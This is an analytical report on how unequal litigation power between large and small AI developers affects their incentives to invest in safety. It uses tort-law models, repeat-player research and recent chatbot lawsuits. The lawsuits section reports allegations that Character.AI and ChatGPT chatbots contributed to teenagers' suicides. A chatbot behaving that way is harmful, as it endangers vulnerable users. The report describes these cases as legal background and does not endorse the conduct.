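# How unequal litigation power shapes safety investment by AI developers of different sizes

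## How the threat of a lawsuit is meant to raise spending on safety

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it and collect money. When an AI system injures someone or damages their property in the United States, the victim will usually turn to tort law, because few rules bind AI developers before an accident happens. The payment compensates the victim, but the threat of it should also prevent accidents, since a developer that expects to pay for them has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. Economists call this spending "care," and it includes testing, safeguards, monitoring and delaying a release.

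The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a stronger reason to spend on safety when victims sue more often, win more often and the company can pay more. Each of these may vary with the company's size. A large developer, meaning one that could pay for most single accidents out of its own funds, has a permanent legal team and can let a case run for years. A small developer, meaning one whose assets are worth less than the damages from one serious accident, usually can't. A common claim is that liability would therefore mainly burden small developers, while large ones settle or outlast the people suing them.

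### What a claimant has to prove

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, presents a hypothetical case in which a company asks a new model, during testing, to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and damages them. The owner of a damaged machine would most likely sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

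The owner must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage is of a kind that courts compensate. The duty is rarely in doubt, since everyone owes one to the people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. To decide whether the company breached it, courts ask what a careful developer would have done, and they give weight to industry standards and safety statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, so a shop that lost a week's sales because the worm hit its supplier might fail the last requirement and get nothing.

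Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took all due care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add to that list. Products liability is another route, but it is only partly strict. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant need only show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift towards negligence for design and warning defects, where the claimant must now point to a reasonable alternative design or a missing warning. Liability remains fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own specification.

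Courts have not clearly decided whether software is a product, so it is unsettled whether any of this applies to AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

A claimant who wins receives damages that should match the harm, but most claims are dismissed or settled before a verdict. Suppose a claimant has an even chance of winning $1,000 million, and a trial would cost each side $20 million in fees. The claimant expects to gain $480 million from a trial and the company expects to lose $520 million, so both are better off settling for an amount between those figures. If proving the case instead costs the claimant $200 million, the least the claimant will accept falls to $300 million, even though the accident is the same.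 Ramakrishnan argues that the burden of proving a developer's carelessness lowers victims' settlements in this way and may stop some from suing at all.

### Why tort is the default

Tort law applies to AI without new legislation because it covers every kind of risky activity unless a statute says otherwise. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls it "an ambient legal phenomenon" for that reason. Software companies have mostly avoided tort liability through disclaimers in their terms of service, but a disclaimer binds only the customer who accepts it, not a third party whose machine is destroyed by a computer worm.

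People who disagree about whether tort law should govern AI agree that it currently does. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best foundation for AI liability and calls regulation of foundation models "anemic". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding certified developers from suits over their customers' misuse, but also describes tort as "America's current default governance mechanism" for frontier development.

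Congress could change the default, and drafts from 2026 would do so in different ways. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for AI firms (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Tort is mostly state law, so the effect of an override would depend heavily on whether it covered ordinary tort claims or only statutes about AI.

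### The developer's choice of care

The standard economic model treats care as a trade-off between two costs. Let x be what the developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Let L be the developer's expected liability: what it expects one accident to cost it in damages, settlements and legal fees, allowing for the chance that nobody sues or that the claim fails. The developer picks the x that minimises

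x + p(x)L

while the cost to society as a whole, counting victims, is x + p(x)H. If L equals H the two sums are identical, so the level of care that is cheapest for the developer is also the cheapest for everyone. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the proof and credits it to Brown in 1973. If L is smaller than H, the developer stops spending too early, because part of each dollar of prevented harm would have been somebody else's loss. This is under-deterrence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same logic to the whole chain of companies behind an AI product: a rule that leaves any of them without exposure invites that company to under-invest.

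An example makes this concrete. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Let p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), so that a developer that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. The developer's total cost is x + 0.1L/(1 + x). Setting the slope of that expression to zero gives (1 + x)² = 0.1L, and therefore

x = √(0.1L) − 1.

Suppose the accident would do 1,000 of harm. The table shows what the developer spends as its expected liability falls below that figure.

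| Expected liability L | Spending on care x | Accident probability | Cost to society, x + p(x) × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 1.4% | 20.2 |
| 250 | 4 | 2% | 24 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.2% | 33.8 |
| 10 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 |

With full liability, the developer spends 9 on care and the accident probability falls to 1%. Because of the square root, care at first shrinks more slowly than liability, L. Halving L costs society little, but cutting it by three quarters doubles the chance of an accident. Once L falls to 10, the developer spends nothing on care.

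In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a similar curve to model how the cost of AI accidents falls as companies add safety training data, and notes that Gordon and Loeb used the same mathematical form for security breaches in 2002. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, so applying the curve to a billion-dollar accident is an assumption made for the sake of arithmetic.

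In Tsoy's model, companies also have some reason to take care without any threat of a lawsuit. Accidents damage their reputations, and a safer AI model lets its provider charge business customers more. Shavell argues more generally that if customers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for dangerous products, and liability would add no further incentive. Liability adds most when the victims are strangers, as with the worm, or when customers can't judge the risk.

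The formula describes strict liability. Under negligence, the developer pays for accidents only if its care fell short of the standard. Suppose a court sets that standard at 9. A developer that spends 9 owes nothing more, but one that spends less must pay for its accidents, which would bring its total cost above 19 when L is 1,000. The developer therefore spends 9. It would keep spending 9 until L fell to 250, when spending less and paying for accidents would cost the same as meeting the standard. Below that point, its spending on care would drop abruptly to under 4.

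A perfectly applied negligence rule therefore withstands weak enforcement better than strict liability does, but courts can't apply it perfectly. They would have to know that the right figure was 9 rather than 6, then determine after the fact what the developer had done, in a technical field where practice changes every few months. Shavell notes that such errors can push care above or below the right level. When the standard is uncertain, the developer has no figure it can rely on to avoid liability, and the smooth formula is the better rough guide.

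### What goes into expected liability

So far L has been a single number. It has several parts, and one way to put them together is

L = s × [w × min(D, A) × (1 − i) + C].

Here, s is the chance that victims sue, w their chance of winning, D the damages, A the developer's assets, i the share of the damages an insurer covers, and C the developer's own legal costs. The same expression applies to settlements, since the parties bargain around what they expect from a trial. These factors compound quickly. Suppose a developer with ample assets and no insurance faces damages of 1,000 and legal costs of 20. If victims sue half the time and win half of those cases, L is 260, and the developer spends 4.1 on care when it should spend 9.

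Size could alter every one of these terms, and not always in the same direction.

Ball argues that the tort system steers claimants towards the party with the most money, regardless of who was most at fault. This would raise the chance of a suit, s, for large developers, though the prospect of facing one might deter other claimants. Claimants may be less likely to win against a company that is often in court and learns from each case. Their chance of winning may also depend on who can find experts. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that close ties between AI companies and leading researchers could limit the supply of independent testimony.

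*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites research by Valerie Hans that found no support for the simple version of the popular belief that juries award higher damages against rich companies. This finding is compatible with Ball's argument, which is about whom claimants choose to sue. A large developer might face more suits without facing larger verdicts.

Legal costs should weigh more on a company that has to hire outside lawyers for its first case than on one whose legal department handles hundreds. The ceiling A matters only to developers that an accident could bankrupt. Insurance weakens the incentive only to the extent that the premium doesn't reflect how careful the developer is.

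Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two of these problems, the chance that nobody sues and the inability to pay, as reasons to combine liability with regulation. Tort law can, in theory, correct the first. If a developer pays for only a fraction q of the harm it does, courts can multiply damages by 1/q, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. If victims sue half the time and win half of those suits, a developer that loses would owe 4,000 for harm of 1,000, so the remedy fails when the developer doesn't have that much.

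A developer can also lower L, what an accident will cost the company, by spending on better lawyers or tighter contracts. This spending leaves an accident just as likely, and the lower L makes care less worthwhile. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe how a company may do this without spending money, by not investigating its model's risks for fear that the record will help a claimant prove negligence. Litigation power, the ability to get a better result from a dispute whatever its merits, therefore affects safety because it lets a company substitute legal defence for care.

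### Burden and incentive

The claim that liability would burden small developers mixes the question of who would be hurt financially with the question of who would change how much care they take. A ruinous cost can have no effect on a company's care, while a trivial cost can have a large effect.

Suppose a developer must pay 5 for lawyers whatever it spends on safety and whether or not it has an accident. It now minimises x + p(x)L + 5, and the best x is the same as before. The extra 5 might close a startup, but it won't make one that survives more careful. Shavell's 2008 dictionary entry gives a more extreme case, in which care has no effect on accidents. Under strict liability, victims would still sue whenever their harm exceeded the cost of suing, so there would be plenty of litigation and no gain in safety. Conversely, if a company could prevent an otherwise certain accident by spending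 a hundredth of the harm, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a suit, nobody sues and the company never takes the precaution.

The choice of legal rule can also change a developer's total cost without changing how much it spends on care. In the worked example, the developer spends 9 on care under both strict liability and an ideal negligence rule. Under strict liability it also expects to pay 10 in damages, which brings its total expected cost to 19 instead of 9.

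Burden also affects safety by influencing whether a developer launches a product at all. A developer would launch a product worth 12 to it under negligence, but not under strict liability, where it has to account for the full cost of 19. Since 19 is also the cost to society, not launching is the right result here. It would be the wrong result if the extra cost were legal fees unconnected to any harm. Tsoy finds a similar tension in regulation, where strict minimum standards raise safety investment but cut profits and may drive a provider from the market.

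The claim about large developers also needs some qualification, because a company that settles still has a reason to spend on safety. In the example, a company that settles every accident for half the harm has an L of 500 and spends 6.1 on care. It matters little that 500 is a small sum to a company worth a trillion dollars, because the model compares a dollar of care with a dollar of expected liability. The company's wealth matters only because it limits what the company can pay. The model assumes that managers make this comparison. The Hyperdimensional essay suggests that for catastrophic harms they probably don't, and that they tend to avoid thinking about such losses.

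Outlasting claimants is different because it lowers L itself. A large developer that expects victims to give up will spend less on safety, without suffering any financial harm. Even though an accident can bankrupt a small developer, the developer has no reason to count any loss beyond its own assets when it decides how much to spend on safety.

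## Why frequent litigants win more and pay less

Some companies are routinely in court, while most of the people who sue them have never sued anyone before. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, argued that this difference gives the company an advantage even when the judge is impartial. If so, a large AI developer can expect to pay for less than the full harm its accidents do, and has less reason to prevent them.

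In Galanter's terms, a repeat player is a party that is often in court over similar matters, has little at stake in any one case and has the money to plan for the long run. Insurance companies are the standard example. A one-shotter is rarely in court, and its claim is either very large relative to its means, like a crash victim's, or too small to be worth the cost of pursuing. The two types are ends of a scale. Frequent appearances alone don't confer the advantage, since a habitual drunk who is often in court gains little from the experience.

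A large developer with a permanent legal department is close to the repeat-player end of the spectrum, while someone whose computer its model has damaged is close to the one-shotter end. A startup facing its first lawsuit is also a one-shotter, so it has no repeat-player advantage over an injured person and would be at a disadvantage against a larger company.

### What experience buys

Repeat players gain an advantage before anyone is hurt, because they draft the contracts their customers sign and keep records with future lawsuits in mind. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) gives the example of a car manufacturer that expects complaints about a particular part, so it plans a legal strategy and pays for research to defend itself.

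When a suit arrives, the company already has specialists and can reuse much of its earlier work. Galanter quotes a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay of disputes between car manufacturers and the dealers whose franchises they had cancelled. A dealer's lawyer had usually never argued a case under the relevant statute, while the manufacturers' lawyers argued one after another, improved the same brief each time and could advise their clients on what records to keep.

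A repeat player also has a reputation to protect. If it gives in easily, the next claimant will ask for more, so its refusal to raise an offer is believable. A one-shotter, without such a reputation, finds it harder to convince the other side that an offer is final. But Galanter notes that a party that will never meet its opponent again can fight as hard as it likes without fear of reprisal.

Companies with many cases can also spread their risk across them. Suppose a victim has an even chance of winning $1 million or nothing. The claim is worth $500,000 on average, but a victim with medical bills may well prefer a certain $300,000. A company facing a hundred such claims can expect to lose about half of them, so the outcome of any one matters little to it. It can hold out for a $300,000 settlement and save an average of $200,000 per claim without winning anything in court.

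Research on car accidents that Galanter cites found that insurers overpaid small claims, perhaps because fighting them would have cost more, and underpaid large ones. He attributes the underpayment to victims accepting less to avoid delay and risk. Crowded courts lengthen the delay, and Grossman and colleagues point out that a claimant needs money to keep a case going until the court hears it.

### How settlements shape the law

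American courts make law as they decide disputes, because later courts follow their rulings. A one-shotter cares about the money at stake and has little interest in the rule the case sets. A repeat player will be back in court under the same rule, so it may be willing to lose money on one case to get a better rule for the next twenty.

Galanter inferred that repeat players will settle the cases in which they expect a bad ruling and fight the ones in which the facts suit them. Settlements generally set no precedent, so the rulings that later courts rely on will come disproportionately from cases that repeat players chose to fight. Those rulings will tend to favour repeat players even if every judge decides every case fairly. In Macaulay's study, the car manufacturers could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, to get guidelines for the future.

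He didn't claim that this strategy explains most of the law. Only a small share of lawsuits involves any disagreement about what the rule is, and judges have views of their own. Companies also don't always follow the strategy that suits them best. Insurers sometimes took large cases to trial when settling would have been cheaper, because approving a large settlement would have put an employee's career at risk. And where claimants' lawyers share information, as they did in car accident cases, even a settlement becomes a kind of precedent for later cases.

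Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, looked for this effect in judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 federal law that entitles workers to time off for illness or a new child. Much of the law on it developed through summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the evidence could support only one outcome. If the employer wins, other employers can cite the ruling. If it loses, the case continues, and the employer can still settle before a court finds for the worker. Workers who settle on good terms get what they wanted, but they leave no ruling in their favor for later judges to rely on. Gertner (2012), in *Losers' Rules*, similarly argues that employers in discrimination cases have every incentive to settle workers' strong cases and litigate the weak ones.

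The legal sociologist Richard Lempert (1999) doubts that the leave cases prove so much. In *A Classic at 25*, he objects that employers may ask for summary judgment out of routine, without thinking about precedent, and that conservative judges could have produced the same pattern of rulings. The data also do not show whether claims that would once have succeeded now fail. Albiston's study is convincing evidence that settlements can distort the published law, but weaker evidence that employers planned the distortion or that workers lost much by it.

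Much of the law on AI is still unsettled, so the first few rulings could govern many later suits. A large developer that expects to face most of those suits has the most to gain from spending money on litigation to win a favourable ruling. Its smaller competitors would benefit from the same ruling without paying for the litigation.

### How often stronger parties win

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 decisions by the supreme courts of 16 US states between 1870 and 1970. They seldom knew how rich the parties were, so they ranked them by type, with individuals at the bottom, companies higher up and large governments at the top. Appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review, which puts whoever appeals at a disadvantage, so they compared how often each side won the appeals it had brought. Stronger parties won 42.0% of theirs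 and weaker parties 36.8%, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points.

In tort cases, businesses had an advantage of 4.3 points over individuals. The advantage was larger in some older disputes, such as those where injured workers sued their employers in tort. Employers had a 12.7-point advantage in those suits, but only 2.4 points under the workers' compensation schemes that replaced them. After the Second World War, the differences in tort cases were small and, if anything, favoured the weaker side. Business organisations had a much larger advantage over small proprietors (16.3 points) than over individuals (1.8 points). The comparison with small proprietors may be more relevant to a startup in a dispute with a much larger company.

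Federal appeals courts seem to favour stronger parties more. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) used a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988. Individuals won 26.1% of their appeals, businesses 30.8% and the federal government 51.3%. In cases between businesses and individuals, about half of which were torts, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points. The federal government's advantage over individuals was 34.5 points. Songer and Sheehan's earlier study of published and unpublished 1986 decisions in three of the twelve federal circuits found a gap of nearly 20 points between the overall scores of businesses and individuals.

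These averages combine periods with very different results. Businesses had an advantage of 33.6 points over individuals between 1937 and 1945, but in the 1960s individuals had an advantage of 6.4 points. Companies presumably didn't become much worse at litigating in the 1960s, so something else, such as the kind of case or the judges' politics, must also have a large effect.

Governments account for much of the overall pattern. Lempert reports that *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999) found that governments, and not necessarily repeat players in general, came out ahead in five state courts. A government has advantages that no AI developer shares. It may have appointed the judges, and they may believe that it acts in the public interest.

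*Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter* (Hamzehzadeh, 2010) examines a random sample of 226 labour and employment cases involving Wal-Mart from the 1960s to the 2000s. It treats Wal-Mart as a one-shotter until the end of the 1980s and as a repeat player afterwards, and finds that the company did better in court as a repeat player, as Galanter's theory predicts. Tracking one company removes some of the differences that confound comparisons between companies. But Wal-Mart also became much richer over those decades, and employment law changed, so the study can't show that experience caused the improvement.

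The pattern does not hold in all courts. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, a study of ten types of litigant before the US Supreme Court over 36 years, found that richer parties had no consistent advantage and that the court's political make-up mattered more. That may have changed since. *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (Scott Morton and Spitz, 2026) argues that the court increasingly favours the wealthy. *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts* (Brace and Hall) examined all 6,750 state supreme court cases decided in 1996 and found that the context in which a court works strongly influences outcomes.

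Israel offers the clearest exception. Its High Court of Justice hears complaints against public agencies without a lower court ruling first. Filing costs about $100, petitioners don't need a lawyer, and the court seldom makes the loser pay costs. Dotan (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, sampled the court's cases from 1986 to 1994 and found that stronger petitioners had only a limited advantage, which disappeared when weaker petitioners had lawyers. Dotan attributes this partly to activist judges. The study doesn't test the theory directly, though, because, as Lempert notes, rich and poor petitioners were suing the state rather than each other.

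In ordinary disputes between companies and individuals, most of the evidence suggests that companies' chance of winning is higher by about five percentage points, with wide variation. That advantage alone would have little effect on safety spending. If it lowered a claimant's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, expected damages would fall by a tenth, and a developer's spending on safety would fall by less than that. Any large effect of litigation power on safety must therefore come mainly through claims that never reach a judgment.

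### What the win rates leave out

Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the disputes that reach a judgment aren't typical. When both sides can see who is likely to win, they have good reason to settle, so the remaining cases are those that either side might win. A company with an overwhelming advantage could therefore settle most claims for very little and still win only about half of those that went to judgment.

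Lempert points to an error in the opposite direction. A high win rate is a poor guide to how much a company pays if the company settles its weak cases generously. Suppose a company faces 100 claims, settles the 60 it would probably lose, and wins 30 of the other 40 in court. It has won three-quarters of its judgments but paid in 70 cases. Defendants in medical malpractice cases win more than half of the trials, yet many claims settle before trial, some for large sums.

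Even with a complete record of payments, nobody could tell whether a company that pays in 70 cases out of 100 is paying too much or too little, because nobody knows how many of those claims were valid. Lempert imagines businesses that win 90% of their debt collection cases when 95% of their claims are valid. They win nearly always, but still less often than they should.

Researchers rarely know what each side wanted from a lawsuit, either. Epp (1999) observes in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* that a party may go to court only to gain time or publicity. If it loses, the data show a defeat even though it got what it wanted. This is a serious gap in studying whether companies outlast claimants, since a company that delays payment for five years and then loses may be quite satisfied.

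It is also unclear whether stronger parties win because they are experienced or because they are rich. Lempert complains that the studies never compare powerful parties that are often in court with equally powerful ones that aren't. They also treat all businesses as repeat players, though many aren't. When Songer and colleagues checked 50 cases from 1988 that involved businesses, only 24 of the businesses had appeared before a federal appeals court in the previous five years.

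Songer and colleagues found that a party's strength mattered more when it was appealing than when it was defending an appeal. According to Lempert, they think experience explains this better than wealth does, because money should help equally in both roles, but only the party that appeals gets to choose its cases. He replies that government lawyers may drop weak cases simply because they have too many. He guesses that stronger parties do fare better in court, but mostly for reasons other than experience, and that companies gain more from lobbying for favourable legislation than from fighting for precedents. The distinction between wealth and experience matters less for a large AI developer, which is likely to have both, than for a newly rich one that has hardly ever been sued.

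### Claimants' lawyers are repeat players too

An injured person may go to court only once, but their lawyer may go every month. Lempert considers lawyers' experience a major omission from Galanter's article and from much of the research that followed. A one-shotter with a specialist lawyer has most of the advantages of experience, including earlier briefs, known experts and a reputation for going to trial.

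Galanter doubted that lawyers would close the gap. Companies buy legal services in bulk, know which lawyers are good and can keep the same ones for years. When he wrote, the specialists who served individuals tended to work alone and had trouble finding clients, partly because professional rules restricted advertising. They also handled many cases and gave each one little attention. But he cited a study of car accident claims in which people with lawyers recovered money more often than people without, and those with negligence specialists recovered more than those with lawyers from general firms.

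Later evidence suggests that lawyers matter a great deal. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and colleagues combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers independently add to their clients' success. If better lawyers account for much of the advantage, an injured person who hires one should be able to reduce it, as the weaker petitioners did in Israel.

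But the lawyer's interests don't always match the client's. A lawyer who deals with the same company repeatedly may prefer a quick settlement even when a trial would suit the client better. Lempert thinks lawyers are less likely to do this to a wealthy client, because they would lose that client's future business. Epp is more optimistic about groups of one-shotters who organise, and cites research on equal pay campaigns in which workers used the law strategically over a long period, much as a company would.

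### A lawsuit as a spending contest

A company that wins most of its lawsuits may be avoiding liability at little expense, or it may be spending heavily on every case. The effect on safety depends on which of these is true, and a simple model of a lawsuit can distinguish them.

Suppose an accident does harm H, and the claimant receives H in damages if the suit succeeds. The claimant puts in legal effort c and the defendant puts in d. The claimant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, c/(c + d). Each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. One unit of effort costs the claimant one dollar and the defendant k dollars. If the defendant loses the case, it loses S, which is at least H.

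The claimant chooses c to make its expected gain as large as possible:

H × c/(c + d) − c.

The defendant chooses d to make its expected cost as small as possible:

S × c/(c + d) + k × d.

Each side adds effort until another dollar of it brings in exactly one dollar. For the claimant this means that H × d/(c + d)² = 1, and for the defendant that S × c/(c + d)² = k. Dividing one condition by the other gives

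d/c = S/(kH).

The defendant therefore puts in three times as much effort as the claimant if it has three times as much at stake, or if its effort costs a third as much. Either way, the claimant wins only a quarter of the time. Both situations can arise in Galanter's account, because a company fighting for a precedent has more at stake than the damages, and a company that can reuse its earlier briefs pays less for its legal work.

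With equal stakes and equal costs, each side spends H/4. When the defendant has either advantage, c is 3H/16 and d is 9H/16. The table shows the results.

| Defendant | Claimant's chance of winning | Defendant's expected loss from the ruling | Defendant's legal costs | Defendant's total cost | Claimant's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same stake and costs as the claimant | 50% | 0.50H | 0.25H | 0.75H | 0.25H |
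| Three times as much at stake | 25% | 0.75H | 0.56H | 1.31H | 0.06H |
| Legal effort at a third of the cost | 25% | 0.25H | 0.19H | 0.44H | 0.06H |

A defendant fighting for a precedent wins three suits out of four, but the accident costs it 1.31H, more than the harm itself. Damages and legal fees make up 0.81H of that, slightly more than a defendant with no advantages would pay, and the rest is the risk of a bad precedent. A company that expects a fight like this has a strong reason to avoid the accident.

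A defendant with cheap legal effort wins as often as one fighting for a precedent, but the accident costs it only 0.44H. In the previous section's care model, the right amount to spend on safety for a harm of 1,000 is 9. The defendant with cheap legal effort would spend 5.6, one on equal terms with the claimant 7.7, and one fighting for a precedent 10.5. Once a claimant has sued, winning more often therefore weakens deterrence only when winning is cheap. Researchers can't tell from win counts alone which kind of defendant they are looking at, so they can't use those counts to settle whether litigation power makes companies less careful.

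### When nobody sues

However, the last column of the table shows that the claimant can expect to gain only 0.06H from suing either of the stronger defendants, after paying for legal effort. If the harm is $1 million, the expected gain is about $62,000, so a $70,000 expert report would make the suit not worth bringing. The defendant would then pay nothing, even if fighting the suit would have been very expensive.

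A defendant's large stake in a case can therefore reduce deterrence if it discourages claimants from suing. The federal judge Richard Posner described a similar effect in a 1995 discrimination case, which Grossman and colleagues quote. The likely award to an hourly worker is seldom large enough to justify spending much on evidence, while the employer has reason to spend heavily on its defence to discourage other workers from suing.

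How much this matters depends on the size of each claim. If a single claimant suffers $1,000 million in harm, the same 6% is more than $60 million, enough to pay for many experts. If a computer worm does the same total damage across a million machines, each owner has lost $1,000 and can expect to gain about $62 by suing alone. A large developer may therefore have less reason to worry about widespread small harms than about a single disaster, even when the totals are equal.

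Most claims that go ahead will settle for an amount between the claimant's net gain from a trial and the defendant's total cost of one. If the two sides split the difference, the payment is 0.50H between equals and 0.25H when the defendant has cheap legal effort. A defendant that fears a bad precedent pays 0.69H, because it will pay extra to keep a judge from deciding the question. This is consistent with the settlements Galanter predicted. But a claimant who urgently needs money won't get half the difference, and one whose fixed cost of going to trial exceeds their expected gain can't credibly threaten a trial.

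The model covers one case at a time, so it may overstate how careful a defendant fighting for a precedent will be. If the defendant wins, later accidents will cost it less, and it will have less reason to prevent them. The model also leaves out the merits of the claim, although a claimant with strong evidence should need less effort to win.

A specialist lawyer can put the claimant back on equal terms by cutting the cost of the claimant's legal effort to a third as well. Each side then wins half the time, and the accident again costs the defendant 0.75H. But many injured people can't pay a lawyer by the hour and instead promise a share of the award. A lawyer who will keep a third of the award has only a third of the stake, which in the model exactly cancels the benefit of the lower costs. The claimant's chance of winning falls back to 25%, and the defendant's cost to 0.44H. Macaulay noticed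 the same limit among the car dealers' lawyers, who could afford to spend only limited time on one case.

A small developer may instead be at a disadvantage. Suppose a startup facing its first lawsuit has to pay outside lawyers to learn the field, so each unit of legal effort costs it three times what it costs the claimant. The claimant wins 75% of the time, and the accident costs the startup 0.94H, more than twice what it would cost a large developer with cheap legal effort. On these assumptions, the startup has nearly the right incentive to be careful, as long as it has the money to pay.

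## What lawsuits against AI developers show so far

In late 2024, families began suing AI companies over deaths linked to chatbots. Ramakrishnan counts these cases among the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Too few of the cases have finished to yet calculate win rates like those for older disputes, but they show who finds a lawyer, how soon companies settle and what companies change in their products afterwards.

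### The families who sued Character.AI and Google

Character.AI is an app for chatting with bots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters or anyone a user invents. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with Google and the app's two founders, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The founders had just returned to Google with dozens of colleagues, in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia was a one-shotter, but her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which both specialise in suing technology companies.

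In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's account is true and asks only whether it would support a legal claim. She treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas the bots expressed. She also declined to hold at that point that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, a ruling that would have given the company a powerful defence. Google argued that it had neither built nor run the app, but the judge kept it in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component and knowingly helped the company.

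Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent. Google and Character.AI's founders joined the settlements. Garcia's suit had lasted less than 15 months and never reached a jury. The parties kept the terms confidential, so the case can't show whether Google, a far larger company, got better terms than Character.AI.

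In Galanter's account, repeat players settle early to avoid unfavourable rulings. Google and Character.AI settled too late to avoid the May 2025 order, which other claimants can now cite, although it comes from a trial court and binds no other judge. By settling, the companies still avoided an appeal, which either side might have won, and a jury's verdict on whether a chatbot had caused the death.

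Because the terms are secret, the public can't work out how strongly the case deters anyone. In the care model from the first section, with harm of 1,000, a company that settles for 900 spends 8.5 on care and one that settles for 100 spends 2.2. What the public knows about Garcia's settlement is consistent with either amount. The next family to sue is also at a disadvantage, because they can't find out what earlier families received unless they hire the same lawyers. Google and YouTube also reached a confidential settlement in a social media case, a month before a Los Angeles trial, as Patton reported in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (2026).

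### Whether lawsuits bankrupted Character.AI

Character Technologies looks like an example of a small developer bankrupted by liability. It had about 70 employees in 2025 and reported assets of $50 million to $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

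Character.AI's accounts suggest that it would have lost money even without legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. Even in its best month, it would have been $4.7 million short before paying staff or lawyers. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, and puts its debts at more than $50 million.

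Character.AI listed legal costs and potential liabilities among the causes of its financial trouble. These may have hurt the company mostly by deterring investors, who have less reason to fund a company if their money may go to claimants. 404 Media's reporter argued that Character.AI differed from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in that those companies kept raising new money. But Character.AI's finances were weak enough that it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits.

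Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). According to The News International's 2026 report on the auction, only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid is cash. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026, to decide whether to approve the sales.

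### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Edelson, a law firm known for class actions, and Tech Justice Law represented them. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Google, which is far larger than OpenAI, chose to settle with the families suing it. A company's size evidently doesn't determine whether it contests a lawsuit.

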